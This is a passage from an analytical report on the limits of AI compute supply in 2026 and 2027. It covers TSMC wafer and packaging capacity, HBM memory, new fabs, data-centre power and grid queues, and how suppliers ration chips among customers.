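The forecast shows how quickly AI was running out of other buyers to displace. If the price elasticity is 0.1 for total supply and 0.3 for demand outside AI, doubling AI spending buys about 20 per cent more wafers when AI has 60 per cent of N3 output, but 10 per cent more when it has 86 per cent.

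Growth in AI's wafer supply should slow for the same reason. Raising AI's share of N3 output from 60 to 86 per cent gives it 1.43 times as many wafers even if total output stays flat. If N3 output also grew by 25 per cent, AI would get about 1.8 times as many. After that, AI's share has little room left to rise, so its supply of N3 wafers can grow only slightly faster than total N3 output.

TSMC's capital spending passed its earlier peak only in 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, although the AI boom began in late 2022. In January 2026 TSMC's managers said that its wafer supply, rather than electricity, was the main bottleneck for AI, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In July an analyst suggested that demand for 3-nanometre and newer wafers exceeded supply by 30 to 50 per cent. Wei gave no number but called the gap "very big".

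N3 supply still grew during the year. N3 brought in 25 per cent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the first quarter, according to the company's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and 33 per cent in the third, according to the Chinese transcript of the October call in 张's *台积电法说会*. Total revenue rose from $35.9 billion to $46.7 billion between those quarters. If wafer revenue grew at the same rate, N3 revenue rose by about 70 per cent, while revenue from the 5-nanometre process hardly changed. Higher prices may explain some of the increase, but TSMC was also converting 5-nanometre tools to N3 and moving some production steps to other factories. SemiAnalysis had expected this kind of effort to push N3 lines above 100 per cent of their rated capacity in the second half of the year.

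### Whether packaging stopped being a limit

SemiAnalysis judged in March that CoWoS packaging was still tight but easing, and that wafers had become the main limit. TSMC had little reason to build packaging lines for processors it could not make. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a TrendForce projection that the CoWoS shortfall would narrow from about 20 per cent early in 2026 to about 10 per cent by the end of the year. According to Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain*, TSMC was aiming for 140,000 CoWoS wafers a month by then, about twice its capacity a year earlier.

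Later reports make the easing look less certain. Wei said in July that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed EMIB-T, a competing packaging method from Intel, because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. It would do so only if some customers could get processors but couldn't package them. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that all three were still in short supply.

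These accounts can be consistent if TSMC plans its packaging capacity to match its wafer capacity. The two limits are then close, and a small change in one customer's orders determines which one binds. Relieving only one limit also adds few chips. If wafers allow 10 million chips and packaging allows 9.8 million, doubling packaging capacity raises output by only 2 per cent.

### Memory in 2026

SemiAnalysis estimates that a bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary DRAM, and nearly four times as much for HBM4, the generation that arrived in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* gives the same three-to-one ratio for the previous generation, and reports that Micron, one of the three HBM makers, expected to supply only half to two-thirds of what its key customers wanted.

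A memory maker can move wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, but by early 2026 it had less reason to. Prices of ordinary DRAM had risen so much that profit margins on it matched or exceeded those on HBM already under contract. SemiAnalysis concluded that AI chip designers would probably have to pay more than their contract prices to get extra HBM, and expected the negotiations for 2027 to reflect this. Moving wafers to HBM also leaves less ordinary DRAM, which AI servers need as well.

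Profits are an imperfect guide to which input is scarcest. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that SK Hynix, the largest supplier of HBM to Nvidia, earned an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion in the third quarter of 2026. That is a margin of about 80 per cent, compared with 59 per cent at TSMC. If both companies charged as much as the market would bear, the difference would suggest that memory was scarcer than wafers. But Wei told analysts that TSMC would not suddenly multiply its prices, because its customers could not survive it, so TSMC's margin may understate how scarce wafers are.

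### Taking wafers and memory from phones

Building a factory takes years, but TSMC can change what an existing N3 line makes much sooner. By Epoch AI's timing, a wafer that goes to an AI processor instead of a phone processor becomes a finished chip about 16 weeks later. SemiAnalysis expected phone makers to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026 and worked out what AI designers could make with some of them:

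| Share of phone wafers moved to AI | Wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | Or extra TPU v7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 22,000 | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million |
| 25% | about 109,000 | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million |

The larger transfer would matter to a single lab. Even if a Rubin were no faster than the older GB200, 0.7 million of them would equal about 1.8 million H100s, slightly more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. But the extra 109,000 wafers would raise the whole AI industry's supply by at most about 17 per cent, because phones used at most about 40 per cent of N3 output, so AI must already have been getting at least 640,000 wafers.

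Designers can turn the extra processors into chips only if they can also get HBM and packaging, as SemiAnalysis points out. Weak phone sales free some memory too. SemiAnalysis calculates that a 25 per cent cut in shipments of consumer devices would free about 7 per cent of the world's DRAM, equal in bits to nearly 80 per cent of 2026's demand for HBM. But HBM needs three times as much wafer capacity per bit, so the same factory space would yield only about 26 per cent of that demand, or 20 per cent if HBM needs four times as much.

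SemiAnalysis's main forecast was a smaller fall in consumer shipments, of 10 to 15 per cent, which it believed memory makers had already planned for. If so, the expected supply already included much of the released memory. In June, Wei described the same adjustment by PC makers, saying they might use less memory and lower their specifications.

TSMC's revenue from phone chips rose slightly between the first and third quarters of 2026, from about $9.3 billion to $9.8 billion. Phones fell from 26 per cent of its total revenue to 21 per cent because revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI, grew much faster, from about $22 billion to $32 billion. TSMC does not publish phone revenue by process, but phone makers were moving their newest designs to N2, its 2-nanometre process. Phone makers may therefore have given up many N3 wafers without buying less from TSMC overall.

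Taking wafers from phone and PC makers helps every AI buyer, so it can raise the compute of two competing labs without changing the ratio between them. It is also a one-time gain, and when AI already uses 86 per cent of N3, taking every remaining wafer would raise its supply by only 16 per cent.

### New wafer factories

Processing more wafers eventually requires more cleanrooms, the filtered halls where chipmaking tools run. SemiAnalysis expected a lack of cleanroom space to keep TSMC from meeting demand for two years, no matter how much customers offered to pay. TSMC has looked for space in its older buildings, and plans to close two factories that process smaller wafers and use the room to support its advanced lines.

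TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches a planned size. In April 2026 it made an exception for N3 and set out three new factories, and in October it added a fourth. The transcript in 张's report gives these dates for volume production:

| N3 factory | Volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan, first new factory | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | third quarter of 2027 |
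| Tainan, second new factory | first half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

Only the first of these will run for much of 2027, so they will do little to ease supply that year, when SemiAnalysis expects AI to take 86 per cent of N3. TSMC can add production at a site it already runs in roughly 15 to 20 months, which is how long it expects to take between announcing the second new Tainan factory and reaching volume production there. An entirely new process takes far longer, with Wei estimating five to seven years to develop one, build the capacity and reach high volume.

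AI chip designers will also move to N2, which offers another way to ease competition for N3. N2 rose from 3 per cent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 8 per cent in the third, and the company expects N2 capacity to more than double in 2027. But phone makers want the same lines, so some of the competition for N3 will move to N2.

TSMC also raised its 2026 capital spending budget, from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion by July. In October it raised its forecast for sales growth to 44 per cent but left the budget unchanged, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports. It had spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months, so it would have to spend at least $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, up from $13.8 billion in the third, to reach the bottom of its range. For 2027, 张 cites forecasts of $85 billion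 from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS.

A larger budget does not increase capacity proportionately. Wei attributed the July budget increase to higher demand and rising tool prices. If tools cost 10 per cent more, for example, a budget that rises by 15 per cent buys less than 5 per cent more equipment.

### The tool shortage

In June, Wei told reporters that TSMC could not get enough equipment for advanced chips and that toolmakers blamed component shortages (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Six weeks later, TSMC's finance chief said he foresaw no bottleneck in its expansion plans because the company prepares with toolmakers well in advance. In October he acknowledged that tools were in tight supply but again pointed to this early planning. TSMC may have reserved enough machines for the factories it has announced but be unable to get more to expand faster. If so,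 extra money from chip designers in late 2026 would add little to output in 2027.

The extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on a wafer may be the hardest tools to replace. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. In March, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argued that the machines were becoming the next bottleneck for AI, according to a post on the forum SemiWiki. In July, an analyst on TSMC's call noted that ASML had just announced more capacity for 2028. Memory makers use the same machines for their most advanced DRAM, so a shortage would limit two terms of the formula at once.

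### New memory plants

Memory makers face similar delays. According to CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, a new plant takes at least two years to build and equip. Mike Howard, a memory analyst at TechInsights, says in a talk abstract published by the industry association SEMI that supply responds slowly to price because tool deliveries, conversions of existing lines and new plants all take years.

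SK Hynix has brought its plans forward and now aims to finish the first cleanroom of its new site at Yongin, South Korea, by February 2027, according to Han (2026), in *SK Hynix races to open Yongin triple-deck fab in 2027*. The plant stacks three production floors. A finished cleanroom still needs tools and trial production, which fits the estimate in CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* that the company's new plants are unlikely to ease the shortage before late 2027. SK Hynix has also moved the schedule for the whole Yongin site forward by 12 years, as part of a plan to spend 1,100 trillion won (about $710 billion) at three sites over the coming decades. It warned that even this would not meet the demand it projects, according to Wang (2026), in *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*.

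Near-term spending is much smaller. SK Hynix planned to invest at least 40 trillion won in capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025. The 2026 figure is less than half of its operating profit in the third quarter alone, and the company also plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, much of it from one-off investment gains. It clearly has the cash to expand faster, but construction time and fear of building too much are obstacles. CIGI describes the industry as wary of a collapse like those that followed earlier booms.

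Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ by years:

- In February, Masters (2026), in *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle*, a summary of research at Gartner, expected no material relief from new capacity before 2028 and a tight DRAM market through 2030.
- In July, Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, reported growing concern among investors that record spending on data centres could end in an oversupply of DRAM.
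- In October, SK Hynix said that the shortage could last through 2030, and Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*, reported that Samsung also expected it to continue for years.

Memory makers benefit when customers expect shortages to last, so their forecasts deserve some discount. Investors seem to have applied one, as SK Hynix's shares lost just over half their value between the middle of the year and late October. There is little disagreement about 2027, however. Manufacturers had finished negotiating much of that year's output by August, and Han (2026), in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*, reported that none was left. The dispute is about 2028 and later, when factories started during the shortage will be running whether or not AI demand has kept growing.

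### Intel and Samsung

Chip designers can also use suppliers other than TSMC. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, described orders moving to other foundries and packaging firms by July 2026. Intel has made the most visible progress in packaging. Amazon and Google have begun to use its EMIB method, to differing degrees, for Trainium and TPU chips. This eases the packaging shortage, but the designers still depend on TSMC to make the processors.

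Samsung offers wafers as well as memory. It has won orders for Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, although Tesla is also using TSMC for both, and it has entered the supply chain for Nvidia's data-centre products. It is reportedly the manufacturer of the chip Anthropic is helping to design. For a lab, a second foundry adds capacity only if it has lines that would otherwise stand idle or make something else.

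Switching foundries is slow because a designer must fit its chip to the new foundry's process, make test chips and wait for the foundry to prepare capacity. Wei estimated that this takes about five years, but he has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving TSMC, and a designer that has already begun work with Samsung or Intel would need less time. Still, a lab that decided in late 2026 to move a chip away from TSMC could not expect much output from the change in 2027.

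### Plants that customers help to pay for

A buyer with plenty of money can bear some of the risk of a new factory. Suppose a memory maker can build a line for $10 billion. The line will be worth $14 billion if demand holds and $4 billion if demand collapses, and the maker thinks the two are equally likely. The expected value is $9 billion, so the maker does not build the line. Now suppose an AI company pays $3 billion in advance, which it gets back as a discount on later purchases if demand holds and loses if demand collapses. The line is then worth $14 billion or $7 billion to the maker, an average of $10.5 billion, so the maker builds it.

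In this example, SK Hynix could pay for the line itself, so the customer's money mainly insures the company against owning an idle one. A promise to buy the output would have a similar effect if the company trusted the customer to keep its promise. SK Hynix already has long-term agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028.

Prepayment can therefore turn a revenue lead into future chips that nobody would otherwise have made. A lab or cloud company that prepays will normally want first claim on those chips, so it may gain relative to its rivals as well as in absolute terms. But construction still takes two years, and if the new line uses tools that would have gone to another factory, part of the gain comes from reducing someone else's supply.

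A customer can go further and build its own factory. Elon Musk is attempting this with his Terafab project, and in October Wei confirmed that TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity. He said several forms of cooperation were possible, but TSMC would have to operate any such plant. Musk could pay for the building and the tools, but the project would still depend on TSMC for the manufacturing process and on the same toolmakers as every other chip factory.

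## Power and data-centre sites

A finished AI chip adds nothing to a lab's compute until it sits in a building with enough electricity and cooling to run it. After the minimum of wafers, memory and packaging comes a second one:

usable compute = min(chips delivered, chips that powered sites can run)

A gigawatt delivered to the servers can run GB200s with as much compute as about 1.2 million H100s, roughly Anthropic's total at the end of 2025. If a site of that size gets its power a year after its chips, that compute sits idle for a year.

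### What a site needs

A large data centre usually takes its electricity from the high-voltage grid through a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a rack of current AI servers draws 120 to 140 kilowatts, and that a rack of Nvidia's coming design will draw almost a megawatt. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, and at that density liquid has to carry it away from the chips. Batteries keep the servers running for the first minutes of a power cut, until backup generators start. The developer needs permission to build on the land, and an air-pollution permit if it wants to burn gas or diesel there.

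Patel adds 20 to 30 per cent to the servers' power draw for cooling and electrical losses, and notes that grid operators want about 20 per cent spare capacity on top. On these figures, a site that makes its own electricity needs about 1.5 gigawatts of generators for each gigawatt of servers.

### The queue for the grid

A developer applies to the local utility for power, and the utility studies whether its lines and substations could carry the new load at peak annual demand. If they could not, the utility lists the upgrades it would have to build. The developer signs an agreement, pays a deposit and waits while the utility orders and installs equipment. The power often comes in stages. In many regions a grid operator, such as PJM in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest or ERCOT in Texas, also checks whether the wider grid can handle the load.

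A data centre can usually be built faster than the grid infrastructure it needs. IrishDentist.ie's *Data centers and AI* (2026), a second-hand and rather weak account of the International Energy Agency's November outlook, gives two to three years for a data centre and about twice that for a high-voltage line or new substation. It puts the wait for a large transformer at two to four years. Global Issues' *AI datacentres pose growing threat to electricity systems worldwide* (2026) reports a warning from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe that developers in many regions build much faster than grids expand.

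Waits for power vary considerably between American regions. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest cluster of data centres, the utility Dominion Energy said in 2024 that sites drawing more than 100 megawatts might wait up to seven years. Texas has been the usual alternative, and Patel recommends it as a place where developers can skip much of the red tape, but its popularity has created a queue there too. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) lists both Texas and Northern Virginia among places where planned projects far exceed what the grid can now support.

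Queues for grid connections overstate demand, because a developer may apply in several places for one project and build only at the site that gets an answer first. To discourage this, Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires developers of sites of 75 megawatts or more to pay at least $100,000 for the first study, show that they control the land, and disclose any similar request elsewhere in the state. The fee is trivial compared with the cost of a data centre, so the disclosure rule probably does more to shorten the queue.

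Money shortens the wait at only some of these steps. A utility normally cannot sell an earlier place in the queue to the highest bidder, so the queue rations grid connections by application date. A developer can offer to pay for the grid upgrades. Anthropic, for example, has promised to cover all the upgrades its data centres need, including the share that other customers would otherwise bear. Such an offer can settle a dispute over who pays, but the utility still has to wait for transformers to be delivered.

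### Ways to pay for speed

*Gas turbines.* Combined-cycle plants, the most efficient type of gas plant, use the exhaust heat of one turbine to drive another and cost about $1,500 per kilowatt. Only GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi make the large turbines. An interviewer recalled a SemiAnalysis estimate that the three could produce a combined 60 gigawatts a year, most of it for buyers other than AI companies. GE Vernova expected to end 2025 with about 80 gigawatts of orders and reserved slots, or four years of work at the 20 gigawatts a year it planned to reach in 2026. Elon Musk has said that he would have to wait until after 2030 for the blades of one turbine he wanted. Turbine orders for data centres rose 70 per cent in 2025, according to IEA figures in Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

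*Smaller turbines and engines.* Patel says developers facing the turbine queue can "just be inefficient" and buy converted aircraft engines, truck-type piston engines or ship engines. Ship engines already power a Microsoft data centre that Nebius runs in New Jersey. He counts more than 16 manufacturers of gas-fired equipment, which together have hundreds of gigawatts of data-centre orders. He thinks a buyer could pay up to $3,500 per kilowatt and still profit.

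Fuel cells make electricity from gas by a chemical reaction, without burning it. Bloom Energy, the main American supplier, promised in 2025 to power a whole Oracle data centre within 90 days, which is very quick for one site. It planned to double its output to two gigawatts a year by the end of 2026, which is still small compared with the turbine makers' output. Patel estimates that fuel cells cost a little more than combined-cycle gas plants, and expects Bloom to expand fast because a new production line soon pays for itself.

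Batteries can power a site during the few hours when the local grid lacks the capacity to serve it, although they generate no electricity themselves. At an illustrative $200 per kilowatt-hour, four hours of storage for a one-gigawatt site would cost $800 million. Eco-Business reports that the IEA expects data centres to host 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030.

*Cutting demand at peak times* is the cheapest option where a utility accepts it. A gigawatt site that gives up a quarter of its power for 100 hours a year loses about 0.3 per cent of its computing and needs no new equipment except the controls. Anthropic says it is investing in systems that do this. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects stuck in connection queues worldwide and estimates that flexible connections and better grid technology could allow up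 to 1,600 gigawatts of them to connect. Those totals include wind farms, solar farms and storage as well as data centres, so they do not show how many AI sites could connect.

*Bitcoin miners' sites.* Bitcoin miners already have working substations and the right to draw power, which other developers are queuing for. TeraWulf, one of the developers behind Anthropic's TPU sites, began as a bitcoin miner. Mining sites were built for machines that tolerate power cuts and simple air cooling, so an AI tenant has to pay for something close to a new data centre on the existing connection. These sites have no order backlog, but their number is fixed, so the gain ends once AI companies have taken the good ones, much as it does with wafers diverted from phone chips.

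### What a year's delay costs

For a site with a gigawatt of servers and 1.5 gigawatts of its own generators, paying $3,500 per kilowatt for the generators instead of $1,500 adds $3 billion, or $600 million a year over five years before interest. Patel estimates that doubling the price of power raises the cost of running an H100 from $1.40 to about $1.50 an hour. A gigawatt can run 690,000 H100s, so the extra ten cents an hour also comes to about $600 million a year.

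The compute itself is far more expensive. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a machine-written summary of the interview, gives a rent of $10 billion a year per gigawatt and says $60 billion of new revenue would require about four gigawatts, or $15 billion of revenue per gigawatt. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). At the same rent, that suggests about $18 billion of revenue per gigawatt.

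So fast power adds about 6 per cent to the rent. Whether it is worth paying depends on how much time it saves and on what the lab keeps after rent:

| Revenue per gigawatt-year | Left after $10 billion of rent | Time saved that repays the extra $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $18 billion | $8 billion | 4.5 months |
| $15 billion | $5 billion | 7 months |
| $12 billion | $2 billion | 18 months |
| $11 billion | $1 billion | 3 years |

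If the lab must pay for the chips whether or not they have power, the rent is a sunk cost, and at $15 billion of revenue the generators pay for themselves in under two and a half months. Almost any of these prices looks good compared with waiting several years for a grid connection.

The lower rows matter because a lab's next gigawatt may earn less than its average one. The lab probably already serves the customers who value its models most, and labs that open new sites at the same time compete for the rest. A lab that signs a contract for expensive power based on this year's revenue per gigawatt is betting that customers will still pay as much when the site opens.

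Fuel prices are a smaller risk than the length of the commitment. According to Anthropic's filing, some planned facilities would generate power from gas on site and pass the fuel costs on to Anthropic, in some cases without a cap. If the generators burn nine million British thermal units of gas per megawatt-hour, a rise of one dollar per million units would cost this site about $100 million a year. Gas would have to become extraordinarily expensive to matter much beside $15 billion of revenue. But some of Anthropic's power and data-centre terms last 20 years, while its Broadcom equipment leases last five.

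### Where money stops working

Patel says that people who saw the shortage coming between 2023 and 2025 bought up capacity from the big turbine makers and now charge a premium for it. A lab that pays the premium moves ahead of another buyer but does not increase the total supply of generating equipment, which grows only when the manufacturers expand or buyers turn to engines and fuel cells.

Skilled workers are scarce as well. The 1.2-gigawatt site that Crusoe is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, employed about 5,000 people at its peak. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts would take over 400,000 workers, and the United States has only about 800,000 electricians. Patel calls labour a "humongous constraint" and expects electricians' wages to double or triple. He thinks developers will get round the shortage by having factories in Asia assemble whole rows of servers with their power and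 cooling, so that fewer people are needed to wire them on site.

Local opposition can also restrict where data centres are built. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data-centre project after residents objected to its use of water and electricity. The developer continued at the same site under county rules, with a cooling design that used less water. A refusal like that delays a project and forces a redesign, but doesn't necessarily prevent the capacity from being built. Musk's company faced opposition to its data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, and put a power plant across the state line. As more places refuse, developers have fewer alternatives, and the remaining sites may not have a gas pipeline or a strong grid nearby.

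Labs can try to win local consent for data centres by compensating residents. Anthropic has promised to cover the increases in household electricity prices that its data centres cause, both from grid upgrades and from the extra demand. The promise covers sites that partners develop for Anthropic's own work. For capacity it leases in existing data centres, the company says only that it is exploring what to do. The promise also doesn't address noise, water use or exhaust fumes, which local councils hear about at least as often as electricity prices.

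### Whether power is the binding limit

Patel argues that power will not stop AI from growing in the United States. Besides on-site generation, he points to spare capacity in the grid, which utilities size for a few hours on the hottest days. If enough batteries and rarely used gas plants covered those hours, he says, data centres could use another 20 per cent of a grid of roughly a terawatt, or 200 gigawatts. He admits that the regulation would not be easy. Anthropic expects the American AI industry to need at least 50 gigawatts over the next several years, and a quarter of Patel's figure would equal that minimum.

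The IEA is much more concerned. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that, in the IEA's November 2026 outlook, 93 large AI sites alone have a projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts, which is close to Britain's peak demand. In some of the main markets, planned data centres would use more power than the whole local system now does at its peak, according to 智通财经's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026). The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* had already reported that shortages of turbines and transformers had worsened over the previous year, and that the number of projects was delaying connections and permits.

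Many of these claims are compatible. Patel's 200 gigawatts is a national total, and spare capacity in one state does not help a site whose local substation is full. He also agrees that the grid queue is bad, so he expects about half of new data-centre capacity at the end of the decade to run on its own generators. The IEA's planned projects include many that nobody will build, so their excess over local peak demand reflects developers' ambitions more than lost compute.

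The forecasts conflict. Davies (2026), in *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, reports that the IEA projects demand of roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, up from 485 in 2025. That increase equals a constant draw of 59 gigawatts, for the whole world over five years. Patel puts AI capacity at 20 or 30 gigawatts for 2026 alone, and he was answering a question about whether power could keep up with 200 gigawatts a year by 2030. The forecasts differ most about on-site gas power. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of it to supply data centres worldwide by 2030, enough for perhaps 10 to 18 gigawatts of servers, while Patel counts hundreds of gigawatts on order.

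Orders are weak evidence because buyers can cancel or duplicate them. Generators in operation by the end of 2027 would be a far better test. The IEA will have been too cautious if on-site gas capacity at data centres has passed 27 gigawatts by then, and Patel will have been too hopeful if most of the generators ordered are still held up by a lack of parts, permits or electricians.

It would also help to know whether chips are sitting in warehouses, which would mean that sites are the limit, or powered halls are standing without servers, which would mean that chips are. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. TSMC's managers thought wafer supply was the tighter limit, though a chipmaker hears more from customers who want chips than from developers who want substations. The data-centre delays behind November's fall in chip rents suggest that some chips had nowhere to be installed. Prices could settle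 the question, because when power is the limit, the rent on a finished site with electricity should rise while the rent on chips falls.

The shortage of power has not stopped growth so far. Electricity use by AI data centres rose 50 per cent in 2025, according to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, and 智通财经 reports that the IEA's satellite tracking found a tenfold increase in capacity in two years. For 2027, with chip output largely fixed, Patel's view seems more accurate for a lab that has already booked gas generators and can pay for them. His case for 200 gigawatts a year is much weaker, because that would require factories, workers and willing towns on a scale that no developer has yet had to find.

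## How suppliers choose among customers

The memory makers had more orders than they could fill in 2026 and relied heavily on raising prices. TSMC mainly rationed its wafers, so a chip designer's willingness to pay had only a limited effect on how many it got.

### Why a supplier would hold its price

A supplier that raises its price during a shortage can lose more on later orders than it gains. In the earlier example of a supplier with 100 units, open bidding raised the price from $1 to $1.40 and brought in an extra $40. Suppose the increase also leads customers to find a second source, and the supplier loses 15 units of orders a year for the next six years. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, is now above 60 per cent, according to SemiMedia. At 60 cents of margin per unit, the supplier would lose $9 a year, or $54 in all. Discounted at 8 per cent a year,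 that loss is worth about $42 today, slightly more than the $40 gained.

Steady orders are especially valuable to a foundry because most of its spending goes to buildings and machines, which cost the same whether busy or idle. It is therefore worth giving up some profit in a boom to keep a customer that continues ordering through a slump.

This reasoning depends on customers being able to leave. Wei estimates that moving a chip to another foundry takes about five years, so TSMC's customers cannot quickly punish it by leaving, but TSMC would also need years to win back any that left. Memory buyers can switch more easily because ordinary DRAM from Samsung can often replace DRAM from Micron. They switch on price anyway, so a memory maker earns little loyalty by holding back on price.

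In *The Theory of Allocation and Its Implications for Marketing and Industrial Structure*, Carlton (1991) argued more generally that rationing can be efficient. Finding the price that clears a market is costly, and a seller who knows its customers can use that knowledge to decide who should get the goods. A foundry that has worked with a designer for ten years knows roughly how many chips the designer can sell and how much a late delivery would hurt, so it may not need an auction to find out. The argument is weaker for AI because such knowledge goes out of date quickly. A supplier that judged Anthropic's needs in 2026 by its size in 2025 would have been wrong by a factor of about ten.

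Rationing can also attract customers who would otherwise stay away. Gilbert and Klemperer (2000), in *An Equilibrium Theory of Rationing*, studied markets where buyers must invest before they know what they will get. Suppose a phone-chip designer has to spend $50 million adapting a chip to TSMC's process. If wafers turn out to be scarce and go to the highest bidder, AI companies outbid the designer and it loses its investment. If TSMC instead keeps the price down and gives the designer an even chance of an allocation worth $200 million more than it costs, the expected gain of $100 million exceeds the investment, so the designer goes ahead. TSMC then has another customer when AI demand is weak. Gilbert and Klemperer accept that rationing is inefficient once the shortage arrives, because some of the supply goes to buyers who value it less.

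A dominant company that doubles its prices in a shortage also risks an investigation by competition authorities. Rationing has legal risks too, because a supplier can use allocations to punish customers who also buy from its rivals. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that American officials were concerned that Nvidia was doing this, and Nvidia replied that it wins on merit. It is unclear how much such worries affect TSMC, and the reason Wei gives in public is trust.

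### What TSMC charges

At TSMC's annual meeting on 4 June 2026, a shareholder asked whether the company could raise prices. The Standard's *TSMC working hard to meet chip demand would like to hike prices* reports that Wei said he would "like to do that", but that TSMC would avoid the abrupt increases some memory firms had imposed. According to KrASIA's *TSMC “not afraid of competition” as CEO wishes Elon Musk good luck*, he ruled out sudden rises of 400 per cent and said customer trust mattered more.

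Wei was promising gradual price changes, not stable prices. In May, TrendForce had reported that TSMC was considering a 15 per cent increase on N3 wafers for the second half of the year, according to The Next Web's *TSMC does not rule out price rises*. In July, Nikkei reported that TSMC was talking with customers about increases of up to 10 per cent for 2027. TSMC would not discuss prices but told reporters that it bases them on long-term customer value, not short-term market conditions (박, 2026, *TSMC, 내년 반도체 생산가격 최대 10% 올린다*).

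Shilov (2026) writes in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* that customers who want more capacity for AI and other high-performance chips than they originally planned would reportedly pay a premium of 10 to 15 per cent, on top of a general increase of 5 to 10 per cent on advanced processes. Customers could then get more wafers by paying more, if TSMC has spare capacity.

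TSMC would probably still have to ration supply even if it raised prices by 25 per cent. Suppose demand exceeds supply by 40 per cent, the middle of the range an analyst suggested on the July call. The price rise would close that gap only if buyers cut their orders by about 1.5 per cent for each one per cent increase. AI chip designers would cut back far less, because their chips sell for many times the cost of the wafer.

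Designers of cheap chips are the most likely to give up wafers. In November, Taiwanese design firms began receiving notices of foundry price increases for early 2027, and some were ready to drop low-end products and use their wafers for custom AI chips and other valuable parts, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026). But the research firm TrendForce expects the steepest increases on 8-inch wafers, which factories process with older methods, so much of the capacity that dropping low-end products frees won't be usable for AI processors.

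Wei's restraint may also be weakening. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that the October earnings call left supply-chain sources thinking TSMC had become more open about its bargaining power.

### How suppliers rank their customers

TSMC does not publish its allocation rules, so most of what outsiders know comes from customers and suppliers who talk to the trade press.

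The simplest rule is to allocate supply in proportion to past purchases. If N3 output grows by 25 per cent, every customer gets 25 per cent more, including one whose own sales have doubled. This protects established buyers. *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales* (Cachon and Lariviere, 1999) examines a version that car makers use with their dealers, known as turn-and-earn. Because this year's purchases determine next year's allocation, buyers have a reason to buy more in quiet years than they otherwise would, which gives the supplier steadier sales.

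Customers can also commit early and for longer. TrendForce's *Broadcom Reportedly Flags TSMC Capacity as 2026 Bottleneck* (2026) reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the company had secured advanced wafers, HBM and the base layers for chip packages through 2028. Another Broadcom manager said that only a few years earlier he would have called TSMC's capacity "unlimited". Liu (2026), in *Cloud AI chipmakers race to secure capacity with long-term deals*, reports that technical strength and low cost are no longer enough to win business, because buyers now choose chip designers partly for the capacity those designers can get.

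A commitment is worth little if the customer cannot pay. In November 2026, reports described a new system at TSMC that sets a credit limit for each customer, based on its balance sheet, past losses, products and prospects. A designer with a limit of $2 billion that ordered $3 billion of wafers would have to pay the other $1 billion in cash. Some customers would also have to prepay to hold their capacity. 张 traces the story to industry sources in Taiwan's Commercial Times, and TechSpot cites a Chinese site with a similar account, so the two probably come from a single report. Faisal (2026) writes in *TSMC Says AI Chip Orders Haven't Budged* that TSMC has not confirmed the story. Faisal expects the scrutiny to fall hardest on designers of custom AI chips, several of which depend on outside financing.

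If the report is right, cash matters even when the price is fixed. Nvidia, Google and Amazon can easily meet a demand for cash, but a small designer with a good chip and a willing customer may not be able to unless the customer puts up the money.

TSMC also checks whether forecasts are believable. Wei said in July that the company plans capacity with its customers and their customers, according to *TSMC boosts US investment by US$100B* (Chen, 2026). It now also considers how far data-centre construction has progressed, according to the November reports. Even if a designer sincerely expects to sell two million chips, TSMC can give the wafers to another customer first if construction has not started on the data centres for half of them.

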